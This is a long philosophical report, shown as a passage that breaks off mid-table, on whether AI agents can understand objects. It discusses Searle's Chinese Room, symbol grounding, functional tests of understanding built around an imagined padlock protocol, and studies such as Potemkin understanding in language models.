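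To get the missing detail, the agent has to observe the object again, which isn't always possible. The locksmith can look for the mark on the padlocks in the shop, but not on those that customers have already taken home. Reasoning from the old abstractions won't recover the detail, because they no longer contain it and compressing a signal can't add information. An agent does better if it remembers what each abstraction leaves out. If it knows it has been ignoring the third switch, it can go back to the hall and look, which it wouldn't know to do if it had only ever heard "porch on, cellar off".

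## Must an agent have purposes or experiences of its own to understand?

The agent in the hall reports on the lamps because somebody asks it to. It has no use for a lit porch, and nothing happens to it if it gives a wrong answer. By the purpose definition, it understands the switches if it has the information its task requires. But the task isn't the agent's own in any obvious sense, and that may affect whether it understands them.

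John Searle argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that it matters a great deal whether an agent has purposes or experiences of its own. People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle thinks we naturally talk about tools as if they had minds because they are "extensions of our purposes", but that the door understands nothing, and neither do his car and adding machine.

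### Where a purpose comes from

The most permissive view is that any task can supply the purpose, whoever sets it. Sánchez Guinea's machine gets its tasks from the person who defines it, and for Søndergaard the standard depends on the interests of whoever attributes understanding. Ordinary cases support this view. An apprentice who takes padlocks apart only because the boss insists can learn as much about them as one who loves locks. The view does seem to imply that a thermostat understands a room, because it has information about the room's temperature and uses it to keep the room warm. But that is mainly because the purpose definition sets such a low standard for an agent's information, since a thermostat that somehow chose its own temperature would understand the room no better.

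Other philosophers think that a purpose must come from the agent's history, and that nobody has to assign it. For Ruth Millikan, the function of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive. Fred Dretske gave a similar role to learning. If a bell causes a state in a rat's brain, and the rat learns to run for food when that state occurs, the state acquires the function of indicating the bell.

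A trained neural network might qualify too, since training strengthens whatever leads to good results. People choose what counts as a good result, but shepherds also chose what to breed sheepdogs for, and sheepdogs still want to herd. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to language models. On Grindrod's account, a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and the world, so its words are about things in the world. The overview points out that this account leaves open whether the model has any mental properties.

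If understanding required a history, two agents with identical abilities could differ in understanding. In a variant of Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of the locksmith. The copy can open, fit and mend padlocks from its first minute, but neither selection nor learning has given it any purposes. Requiring a history would imply that the copy doesn't understand padlocks, which is hard to believe.

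A third view requires the agent to have something at stake, such as its own survival. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues discuss several versions of this view in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* and reject it. In one version, sugar has value for a bacterium that swims towards it because the bacterium's metabolism needs it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability measure quantifies a similar idea. Critics of AI add that any goal an engineer gives a program is arbitrary from the program's point of view.

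Botelho and colleagues reply that a bacterium follows rules just as a program does, so its behaviour also has meaning only to an observer. This reply is weak, because a bacterium that swims away from sugar will starve whether or not anyone is watching. A better reply is that having something to lose doesn't by itself improve an agent's understanding. If engineers wired a lock-mending robot to destroy its own battery after a failed repair, it would have something to lose but wouldn't know any more about padlocks.

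### A program that discovers its goals

Botelho and colleagues tried to get a program with no notion of goals to attribute goals to itself. One part of the program, the executor, follows fixed instructions to move three blocks around a table with four places, always finishing with block A on B and B on C. Another part, the observer, monitors the moves but starts with no information about their effects or purpose.

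The blocks can start in 120 arrangements, and the executor handled all of them. The observer then looked for statements that were true at the end of every run but not all the time. It found that A was on B, B was on C and nothing was on A, and recorded these as its goals. The stack's place was not a goal because the stack could stand on any of the four places. The observer also worked out what each move requires and changes, and that B has to be on C before A goes on B. It could then explain individual moves. For example, taking A off B was useful in one run because it left B free to go on C.

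Botelho and colleagues define the first-person meaning of something as its relation to an agent's goals and abilities, as the agent recognises it. They say it doesn't matter whether the agent really has goals, as long as it sees itself as having them. But the observer found only that every run ended the same way. If it had watched 120 marbles roll around a bowl, the same calculation would have assigned them the goal of reaching the bottom.

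The third goal on the list, that A be clear, may be only a side effect, since nothing is on A whenever the blocks are in the right order. The difference would matter if someone put a coin on top of the finished stack. An agent that wanted A to be clear would remove the coin, while an agent that wanted only the stack would leave it. Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't tell a goal from a side effect, and suggest letting it run experiments to find out.

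The program's learned goals can come to guide what it does. In one run, the executor put A on B, took it off again, put B on C and then put A back on B. Botelho and colleagues gave the learned goals and descriptions of the moves to a planning algorithm, which found a better solution. Three moves are enough, because A can go straight to the table. The agent could then use what it had learned to do something its original instructions didn't contain.

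The programmers chose the stack, so the permissive view is the only one that clearly accepts this purpose. The observer learned the goal but didn't set it, and the agent loses nothing if the stack falls. Yet the agent came to understand its task better by learning what its moves do and how they combine, which would have been equally true if it had chosen the stack itself. Understanding therefore seems to depend on whether an agent can use a purpose to guide its actions, not on where the purpose came from. Even so, this program is a limited example of understanding an object, since Botelho and colleagues claim to have found meanings only for its actions and for facts about the blocks, not for the blocks themselves.

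### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known argument grants that a machine can perform well. Its original target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say he didn't, although the story never states this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a store of general information about restaurants.

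Searle imagines sitting in a locked room without knowing any Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. Searle doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions about the story. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about. Since a computer running these rules as a program would do only what Searle does, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

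This argument threatens both definitions because the room seems to meet them. It has information that helps to answer the questions, and its script links restaurants, hamburgers and bills much as a system of abstractions would. But both definitions require the agent to have information or abstractions about an object. Searle's rules are about the shapes of symbols, and it isn't clear that anything in the room is about hamburgers. Under the purpose definition, Searle himself understands the symbols for the purpose of matching them but doesn't understand restaurants, which is a sensible result. It is less clear whether the room understands restaurants under that definition.

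According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a further reply, that even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, running the program may create a distinct mind that does. If someone asked in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer would come from the program, not from Searle's memory. The philosopher David Cole adds that one person could run a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The answers might seem to come from two people with different memories, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. Searle's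 ignorance would then be poor evidence about what either of them understood.

We also have reason to distrust the intuition that the room understands nothing. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare the room to someone waving a magnet in the dark. Nobody can wave a magnet fast enough to make visible light, so the darkness doesn't refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Similarly, a person working through a program by hand may be far too slow for us to recognise the result as understanding.

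These replies show that Searle hasn't proved that no program can understand, but they don't show that the room understands. Searle is right that good answers alone don't settle whether it does, because the second clerk, with a long enough list, could also give good answers about padlocks.

### Symbols that lead only to symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought Searle had found a real problem but that engineers could solve it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains Harnad's comparison with a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds only more Chinese words, and looking those up leads to still more. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that the symbols in a book aren't meaningful to the book. Solving the symbol grounding problem would require a machine's symbols to mean something to the machine itself, and not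 just to the people who interpret them.

This is mainly a problem for the system definition. A dictionary links each word to many others, as a system of abstractions does, but it doesn't link any of them to things outside the dictionary. Sánchez Guinea's lists of positions have the same problem, which is why the robot that chops onions and the robot that twists locks can have identical lists. The purpose definition does better if the purpose is to do something in the world, because a robot whose symbols had no connection to padlocks would be unlikely to open one.

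*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out Harnad's solution. An agent's senses first produce something like a copy of their input, which lets the agent judge how alike two things are. The agent then reduces these copies to the features it needs to sort things into categories. The categories give meaning to a basic set of symbols, and the agent can combine these symbols to build the rest. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise a zebra at first sight.

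Harnad's categories are abstractions because they keep what matters and drop the rest. The system definition can therefore adopt this solution by requiring the lowest abstractions to come from the senses or from actions. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes a machine that matches people only in conversation from one that also matches what they can do with things. Only the second machine's words are grounded in what it can do.

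Searle wasn't persuaded that a robot body would help. The signals from its camera could come into the room as more symbols, and he could process them without knowing that they came from a camera. But this again shows only what Searle would fail to understand. A stronger objection is that even a device that understands nothing can have a reliable connection to an object. A supermarket scanner connects a barcode to a tin of beans almost without error, but the barcode means nothing to it. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) similarly distinguishes connecting a symbol to a physical thing from the general problem of how anything can be about something else. Freeborn's account can answer the scanner objection because it requires the agent to have a model from which it can derive facts, as well as links between the model and the thing.

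### The octopus and the bear

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models with a story that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of them, which works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however large the system gets.

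The octopus story is a better objection to the system definition than to the purpose definition. The octopus has an elaborate system of links between words but has never encountered anything the words stand for. Under the purpose definition, it has the information it needs for small talk but not the information it needs to help someone facing a bear, which is also what the story illustrates.

But the octopus may fail with the bear only because the islanders never discussed bears. If they had spent years exchanging advice about animal attacks, it could have passed on something useful. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bears and can generate advice on what to do about one. If giving good advice doesn't count as understanding, the objection no longer depends on the octopus failing and becomes much the same as Searle's.

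Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning may not require contact with things. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise their view, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People have concepts of justice, prime numbers and quarks without ever having perceived them, and a machine could learn the relations among such concepts from text. If this is right, the objection to the system definition fails.

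The reply is strongest for prime numbers. There is little more to a number's being prime than how it relates to other numbers, so an agent that grasped all those relations would miss little. The reply is weaker for quarks, since physicists connect their theory to instrument readings. It is weakest for padlocks, because someone who knew every relation between "shackle", "spring" and "key" might still not recognise a padlock on a door.

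Even for physical things, though, an agent may need only a few direct connections. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a text grid and a few examples of what direction words such as "left" and "north" meant in it. The model could then use direction words that weren't in the examples. It could still do this when they rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled the pairing of words and directions. The model seems to have learned from text how directions relate to each other, so a few examples were enough to establish what the other direction words meant in the grid. This fits Harnad's idea that grounding some symbols can ground many others, although the grid was itself only text.

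A different reply is that the speaker doesn't need contact with a thing if other people have had that contact. You can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because you belong to a community that uses the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that language models may inherit reference in this way from the people who wrote their training texts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use a name as others do, and that models can't have such intentions. Either way, reference is not enough for understanding. Someone who has just overheard the name "Peano" can refer to him by asking who Peano was, while understanding nothing about him or his work.

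The octopus is also a poor model of AI systems that can act. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent can delete a file and then find that it can no longer open it, which gives it feedback on its use of the words "delete" and "file". A program handles files as directly as a locksmith handles padlocks. They add that this feedback has no physical stakes, since the agent can't hurt itself in any meaningful sense. That is a serious limitation only if understanding requires stakes.

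### Does grasping require experience?

Even an agent with cameras, motors and a battery to protect might have no experiences. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024), in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, argue that an agent without experiences would not understand anything in the strong sense. In this sense, understanding means grasping a meaning, which requires a subject who is aware of what it grasps. Their example is a student who struggles with a mathematical concept and finally "sees it". They contrast this with understanding in a soft sense, which involves only associating stimuli with responses and needs no subject.

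Garrido-Merchán and Blanco anticipate the complaint that they have excluded machines by definition. They answer that they base the definition on observing how humans, and probably other animals, understand. But if every case they observe involves a conscious being, the observations can't show whether experience is part of understanding or just accompanies it. A person can also feel that they understand something when they don't, or understand it without having that feeling. Someone who finds the refrigerator unplugged may feel that they understand why it stopped and be wrong. A locksmith may free a jammed padlock while talking about football and have no such feeling.

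Their other argument is that rules and statistics are enough to explain what present AI systems do, so there is no need to suppose that the systems understand. This works if understanding is something added to the processing, but not if it depends on how the processing is organised. A computer that looks up falling distances in a table and one that calculates them with a formula both just process information, but they differ in an important way.

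Searle and Harnad also came to link understanding with consciousness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's original argument doesn't directly support this. It adds that those who reject the link can hold that a program might understand a language without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, just as anything that holds a door open can be a doorstop. On this view, grasping how a padlock works means being able to use the connections between its parts to predict and explain what it does and to repair it. Freeborn's conditions and both definitions in this report are functional in this sense. Botelho and colleagues take a position in between. A parent who is aware that the children are home has that information and also feels something about it. Botelho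 and colleagues call the information without the feeling "cold" awareness. They claim only cold meanings for their program, and think that fully first-person meanings would have to be felt.

The functional view is better for deciding whether an agent understands padlocks, because the locksmith and the clerk differ only in what they can do and how their information fits together. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco may still be describing something real, namely what it is like for a conscious person when something makes sense, but an agent could lack that experience and still know why the padlock has jammed.

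### Consciousness and moral status

An agent that understands something in the functional sense may or may not be conscious. Computational functionalism holds that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Its supporters doubt that a person would stop being conscious if their neurons were replaced one at a time with silicon parts that did exactly the same job. But even if this theory is true, the computations needed to understand padlocks may not be the ones needed for consciousness. Van Duijn and colleagues list features that various theories connect with consciousness, such as feedback loops, monitoring of one's own states, and a small workspace whose contents are available to the rest of the system. A program could be excellent at diagnosing padlocks without any of these features.

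Finding such a feature wouldn't settle the question either. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that a language model had something like a workspace that held a few dozen concepts at a time. Disabling it left the model's writing fluent but impaired its flexible reasoning. They took no position on whether the model had experiences.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects computational functionalism. He thinks consciousness is closely tied to being a body that has to keep itself alive. If so, an agent could understand many subjects in the functional sense without being conscious of anything. Having something at stake might then be necessary for consciousness, even though it isn't necessary for understanding.

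Whether an agent understands is a separate question from whether it has moral status, which many people think depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A mouse in the shed understands nothing about the padlock but can probably suffer, which is a reason not to hurt it. Nobody thinks that the locksmith's pain matters more than the clerk's because the locksmith understands padlocks better. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accordingly recommends describing what language models can do in functional terms, without treating fluent language as evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing. Limited understanding shouldn't be treated as evidence against moral standing either, since a system that understands very little might still be able to suffer.

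## How could an artificial agent's understanding be tested?

If an agent can understand padlocks without feeling anything about them, we can test its understanding by examining what it does and how its information fits together. The locksmith would pass a useful test, and the clerk, who has only memorised the combination, would fail it.

### Four tests and how to fool them

Thórisson and colleagues tie meaning to an agent's goals and understanding to the quality of its models. They describe a phenomenon as a set of elements and the relations that connect them to each other and to things outside the phenomenon. A padlock's inner relations connect its dials, spring and shackle, while its outer relations connect it to the door, the weather and burglars. An agent understands the padlock better when its models cover more of the elements (completeness) and represent the relevant ones more correctly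 (accuracy).

An agent can be strong on one kind of relation and weak on the other. A watchmaker might be able to rebuild a padlock but see nothing wrong with fitting it to a rotten door. An insurer might know exactly which padlocks thieves can defeat but not know what is inside them. This is close to the system definition, although the word "relevant" allows for a purpose.

Thórisson and colleagues propose testing whether an agent can predict a phenomenon, achieve goals with it, explain it and recreate it. Each of the four tests gives a score from 0 to 1.

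*What It Means for an Agent to Understand an Object* considers prediction the crudest evidence of understanding because it requires only correlations. Someone who notices that a padlock jams whenever the gutters overflow can predict the next jam without knowing about rust.

To achieve a goal, an agent usually has to know what causes what, so success is some evidence of understanding. But the clerk can open the padlock knowing only four digits, and a hammer also opens a cheap one. An agent that does understand the padlock can still fail, for example because its gripper is too weak to turn the dials. Thórisson and colleagues therefore ask the agent for an effective plan instead of having it carry out the task, though they note that it then needs a language to write the plan in.

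Asking an agent to explain what it did can reveal that it succeeded through a lucky trick. But the boy whose house burned down could memorise an explanation, and a skilled locksmith might be very bad at giving one.

Recreating a phenomenon means producing a model detailed enough to replicate its necessary and sufficient features. Thórisson and colleagues think this is perhaps the strongest evidence of understanding. But someone with a mould can copy a padlock part by part, including an accidental scratch on the case, without knowing which features matter. Asking them for a padlock twice the size, or one made of different materials, would show whether they know.

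Thórisson and colleagues conclude that a proper assessment needs all four tests, and that understanding isn't identical to any one of the abilities tested. Using all four makes sense because fooling each one takes a different trick. But an agent that knew the tests in advance could still pass them by memorising a prediction, a plan, an explanation and a set of drawings.

### An agent that learned to give interviews

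Thórisson and colleagues tried out their theory on AERA, a system for building agents that learn by observation. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, describes two experiments in which an AERA agent named S1 watched two people hold mock television interviews. Motion sensors and microphones recorded the people's movements and speech.

S1 began with a handful of goals, some categories for what it sensed, and a few basic commands, such as moving its hand and pointing. It was given no grammar. One of its goals was to please the interviewer, which it achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question.

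From its observations, S1 built many small models, each linking a cause to an effect. It ran the models forwards from the present to make predictions and backwards from a goal to make plans. It built new models when a prediction failed or when it reached a goal unexpectedly, and it discarded models that did badly.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes and then played either role for ten minutes without a mistake. It had learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, and that "it" refers to the object that matters most at that moment.

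The second experiment used a vocabulary of 100 words and longer conversations about recycling cans, bottles and paper. S1 watched for about 20 hours and learned to take turns, answer questions and interrupt when an interview was running late. Thórisson and colleagues found four minor grammatical errors in its 73 utterances and no errors in its other skills.

S1 learned a great deal from a small start, but its results are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. The researchers let S1 watch until it could predict the main events of an interview, then tested it on the same kind of interview, about the same objects, with one of the people it had watched. S1 therefore succeeded at a stated purpose under familiar conditions. Thórisson and colleagues say that S1 only partly demonstrated explanation and recreation. Their evidence is that engineers can read S1's models because they directly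 represent causes and effects. This lets the engineers explain what S1 does, but it doesn't show that S1 could explain an interview to anyone.

It also matters which object S1 was supposed to understand. If S1 says that making new paper causes 75% more air pollution than recycling does, that is some evidence that it understood interviews but hardly any that it understood paper. A better test of whether it understood paper would be to ask what would happen to the figure if the paper mill switched to wind power.

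Nivel and colleagues report that S1 had difficulty with hidden causes because it learned only from surprises in what it observed. It would probably have had trouble with a padlock, whose mechanism is almost entirely hidden inside the case.

### Which system is taking the test?

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, propose a more general framework based on "composition". A subject composes when it turns a list of inputs into an output. The inputs can be questions, tools, pictures or anything else. A verifier, who may be a person or another machine, decides which inputs are relevant to an object and how good the outputs are. In the verifier's view, the complete set of relevant inputs, paired with the subject's outputs, fully describes the subject's understanding of the object.

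This allows for tests that don't look like exams. Zhang and colleagues mention that the novelist Vladimir Nabokov had his literature students draw the layout of Dr Jekyll's house. A verifier testing whether Charlie understands why the sky is blue might ask to see the moon's blue sky, to check whether Charlie realises that the moon doesn't have one.

The framework sets no standard for how good the outputs have to be, and the result depends on the verifier. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who can't tell English from French, watches an AI model handle French, and concludes that it understands English. So someone verifying whether an agent understands padlocks should know a good deal about padlocks.

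The paper's most useful example is about a driver called Bob, who can't explain or identify safe driving. He drives a car with a safety system, follows its prompts and has an excellent driving record. The system contains many rules for safe driving but can't drive. The question is whether Bob understands safe driving.

Zhang and colleagues allow that Bob can be described as using the safety system, the safety system as using Bob, or the car as using both. They also allow a tester to treat the whole combination as the subject. This leads to a good rule for testing, that a result belongs to whatever combination of parts took the test. Bob's record shows that he drives safely with the safety system, but not how he would drive without it.

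A tester can find out what each part contributes by swapping them. Suppose Bob drives safely with the system but has accidents without it, and the same is true of other drivers. Then the knowledge of safety is mostly in the system, and Bob supplies the steering. If Bob is still safe after the system breaks down a year later, he has learned something from it. Zhang and colleagues call anything that improves the outputs a "catalyst" and describe learning as the ability to make new catalysts inside oneself.

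The same question comes up whenever an AI agent can search the internet or consult a manual. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model by itself, that model with access to such resources, and the model and its resources as one unit. An open-book test is fine, since locksmiths use manuals too. But if the model passes only with the manual, the tester shouldn't report that the model by itself understands padlocks. A person who keeps rewording a question until the agent gets it right is also part of the system that passed.

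### Tests that separate the two definitions

Under the short form of the purpose definition, an agent that reliably opens the shed needs to pass no other test. The system definition requires more, and some of its requirements appear in Bernard Zeigler's 1986 description of what it takes for a system to know about a class of objects. *An Ontology-Based Dictionary of Understanding as a Basis for Software Agents* (Yilmaz, Ghassem-Aghaee and Ören, 2007) quotes this description. Such a system can produce examples of the class, recognise its members and tell them apart, answer questions about them and take account of changes in them.

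To test understanding beyond a stated purpose, testers can announce the purpose only after the agent has finished learning. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built tests like this from 43 small grid worlds. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or score. It then has to choose the missing part of a picture from six options, notice when one of the world's rules has changed, or bring about a particular arrangement. People did much better than the five AI models tested. Warrier and colleagues did tell each agent beforehand which type of task to expect, so the purpose wasn't completely hidden.

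There is a mathematical reason to think that success at many purposes is better evidence than success at one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can work out how its world behaves. If an action really has probability P of leading to some result, the estimate P̂ satisfies

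|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed and observes which one it pursues, since a competent agent will tend to pick the likelier one. Suppose the probability being estimated, P, is 0.5 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, so that δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of only two steps, the estimate could be off by as much as 0.75, which makes it useless. The error falls to at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps. Richens and colleagues prove that no such method can work for agents that are good only at getting the next step right.

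So an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks unless its way of choosing actions contains accurate information about its world. Containing that information isn't quite the same as understanding, because the proof applies to any agent that behaves well enough, including one that looks up every action in an enormous list. The list would contain the information in the way that a tree's rings contain a record of past rainfall. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan.

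They also point out that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. A tester should therefore change the padlock as well as the purpose. The OpenLock task does this with a door and seven levers, some of which do nothing. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) describes giving the agent 30 attempts to find three ways of opening the door, with two lever movements and a try at the door per attempt. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) describes moving the agent to a new room afterwards, where the levers are in different positions but may depend on each other in the same way. A memorised sequence of positions is useless there, but an agent that has learned how the levers depend on each other has a head start.

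The following tests can separate the two definitions:

| Test | What a pass shows | How an agent could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a stated purpose | The agent has information that serves this purpose | Memorised steps, luck, or a helper that does the hard part |
| Success on a purpose announced afterwards | The agent kept information that the first purpose didn't need | The new purpose needs only the old information, or the agent guessed what was coming |
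| Telling the object apart from near look-alikes | The agent's groupings follow differences that matter | A scratch, a label or some other accidental clue |
| Moving between levels of detail | The agent can connect the parts to the behaviour of the whole | A memorised explanation |
| Consistent answers across contexts | One abstraction serves in several settings | The same answer every time, including when it should change |

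The purpose definition requires only the test in the first row, although a defender of that definition who counts many possible purposes would also accept the second. The other three tests check for the links and distinctions that the system definition requires.

### A protocol for a padlock

An agent doesn't need language to take tests like these. In *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013) gave ten cockatoos a box of food held shut by five interlocking devices. Six birds learned to open it, but only one did so without a demonstration or a gradual introduction to the locks. The researchers then changed the order of the locks or disabled some, and the birds adjusted in most of these tests. A bird that had only memorised five movements would have gone on making all of them. *Challenges and advanced concepts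 for the assessment of learning and memory function* describes another method, which uses boxes that open in several ways. Researchers block the way an animal has learned and see whether it finds another.

A test of an artificial agent should start with a new kind of padlock, because the agent's training data may describe every existing kind. Suppose the tester makes a brass padlock with four dials and a steel ball inside. The ball blocks the shackle and rolls clear only when the padlock is upside down. The agent is a robot arm with a camera and a control program that has no internet connection. The tester gives it the combination and an hour with several of these padlocks, including one with a window in the side.

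The stated purpose is to open the padlock ten times in a row. An agent that chose at random each time whether to hold it upside down would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but a clerk who had learned "turn it over, set the dials, pull" would succeed easily.

The tester then puts a magnet on the bench and asks the agent to open the padlock without turning it over. The agent has to realise that the magnet can pull the ball out of the way. This is a good second purpose because someone can achieve the first without ever thinking about the ball or what it is made of.

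For the look-alikes, the tester makes padlocks that have the same case but no ball, or a brass ball that a magnet won't move. Others have the same mechanism but a different colour. The tester should also place any scratches and labels at random. The agent can tilt the padlocks, listen to them and try the magnet, and has to say whether two padlocks work in the same way. An agent that guessed at random would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right about 2% of the time.

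The tester can test levels of detail by asking what would happen if rust fixed the ball in place. If the ball was blocking the shackle, the padlock won't open either way up, and if it was clear of the shackle, the padlock will open both ways up. The agent should also be able to reason in the other direction, and suspect that the ball is missing or stuck when a padlock of this kind opens the right way up.

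To test consistency, the tester presents the same problem with a real padlock, a photograph, a drawing and a description in words. In one version, the padlock should already be hanging upside down. An agent that understands the mechanism will leave it as it is, while an agent that has memorised "turn it over" will turn it the wrong way.

Several controls would make the results more believable:

- **Luck.** The tester should work out how well a guesser would do, because the answer can be surprising. Take a simple version of OpenLock in which each lever moves only one way and every attempt uses two different levers. There are then 42 possible attempts, and an agent that tried 30 of them at random would find all three solutions about 35% of the time.
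- **Memorised answers.** An identical agent that hasn't explored the padlocks should take the same tests. If it does just as well, the first agent's success didn't come from anything it learned about these padlocks. The tester should also draw many cases at random from a very large number of variations. An agent whose list covered 90% of them would have a 12% chance of getting 20 cases right, but only about one chance in 38,000 of getting 100 right.
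- **Outside help.** The tester should record every tool, manual and person the agent can use, and repeat the tests without each of them. If the gripper is too weak, a person can carry out the agent's instructions, but must follow them literally and not quietly correct them.
- **Bad marking.** People who know the mechanism should write the questions and the acceptable answers beforehand, and mark the results without knowing which agent produced them.

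The tester should report the five results separately, because an average would hide which tests an agent failed. The clerk might pass only the first test. A robot that keeps dropping the padlock might fail the first test and pass all the others, as might a retired locksmith with shaky hands.

### What looking inside adds

Two agents could give the same answers throughout the protocol, even though one works out where the ball is and the other consults a list. Some philosophers would say that the two agents understand the padlock equally well. *The mark of understanding* (2021), for example, defends abilities as the proper mark of understanding. Chen and colleagues contrast such accounts with model-based accounts, on which good performance is only evidence of the right internal structure.

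Examining how an agent works internally is useful on either account, because any test covers a limited number of cases, and people who credit an agent with an ability expect it to succeed in others. If a tester finds that the control program calculates the ball's position from the tilt of the padlock, the tester has a reason to expect the right answer at a tilt of 130 degrees, even if nobody has tried it.

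Finding an internal state that correlates with the ball's position doesn't show that the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues add that if researchers train a separate program to find the state, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the program or partly in both. A better test is to alter the state so that it represents the ball as clear, and see whether the agent stops turning the padlock over. The tester should also move the real ball and check that the state changes with it. Success on both tests would be good evidence for the stable links that Freeborn calls bridge principles.

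Another approach is to disable a component and see what the agent can no longer do. AI researchers call this ablation, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a way to find an agent's inner catalysts. The results need careful interpretation because many components help with everything. Zhang and colleagues count a student's blood sugar among the catalysts of understanding physics, for example, but blood sugar doesn't represent Newton's laws. There is much stronger evidence that a component represents the ball if disabling it ruins the agent's answers about the ball but leaves its handling of ordinary padlocks intact.

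Inspection can also show that a poor performer knows more than its behaviour suggests. An agent might have an accurate model of the padlock but be bad at planning. But a good internal model may not be enough for understanding if the agent often fails to use it correctly. Chen and colleagues note that we would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they often misapply it, even if their brain encoded the law.

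The weight given to internal evidence depends on the definition of understanding. Under the purpose definition, an agent's inner workings matter mainly because they help predict whether it will keep succeeding. Under the system definition, they are part of what the tester is trying to establish, because a long enough list could imitate a system of abstractions in every case anyone tried.

Outsiders often can't inspect how an artificial agent works, since companies may keep that private. Richens and colleagues' method needs only the agent's choices, so outsiders could still use it in principle. But their proof covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely, so it doesn't cover one where a ball is hidden in a padlock's case.

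## What do tests show about present AI systems?

Researchers have run tests that resemble parts of the imaginary padlock protocol. They give an AI system a task it does well, then a second task that should be easy for anyone who understood the first. Sometimes they also examine how the system works inside.

One early test used a standard puzzle about false beliefs, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could say what this person would expect to find inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed the puzzle, for example by making the bag transparent. In many such variations, the model still answered as though the person couldn't see the popcorn, so it had failed to distinguish the puzzle from a similar one. But other researchers later found that many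 of these errors disappeared when the puzzle stated that people can see through a transparent bag. The models had often missed this fact rather than the idea of a false belief, so a failed test may not show what went wrong.

### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher can test a whole subject with a few questions because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for a definition exposes the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a minimal set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A keystone is a valid test for a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the same ways that people do. A machine that passes the keystone but still has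 the concept wrong has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

To look for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, called V3 and R1. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each model three ways to use the concepts it had defined correctly:

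| Task | Wrong answers overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | 28% | DeepSeek-R1, 24% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
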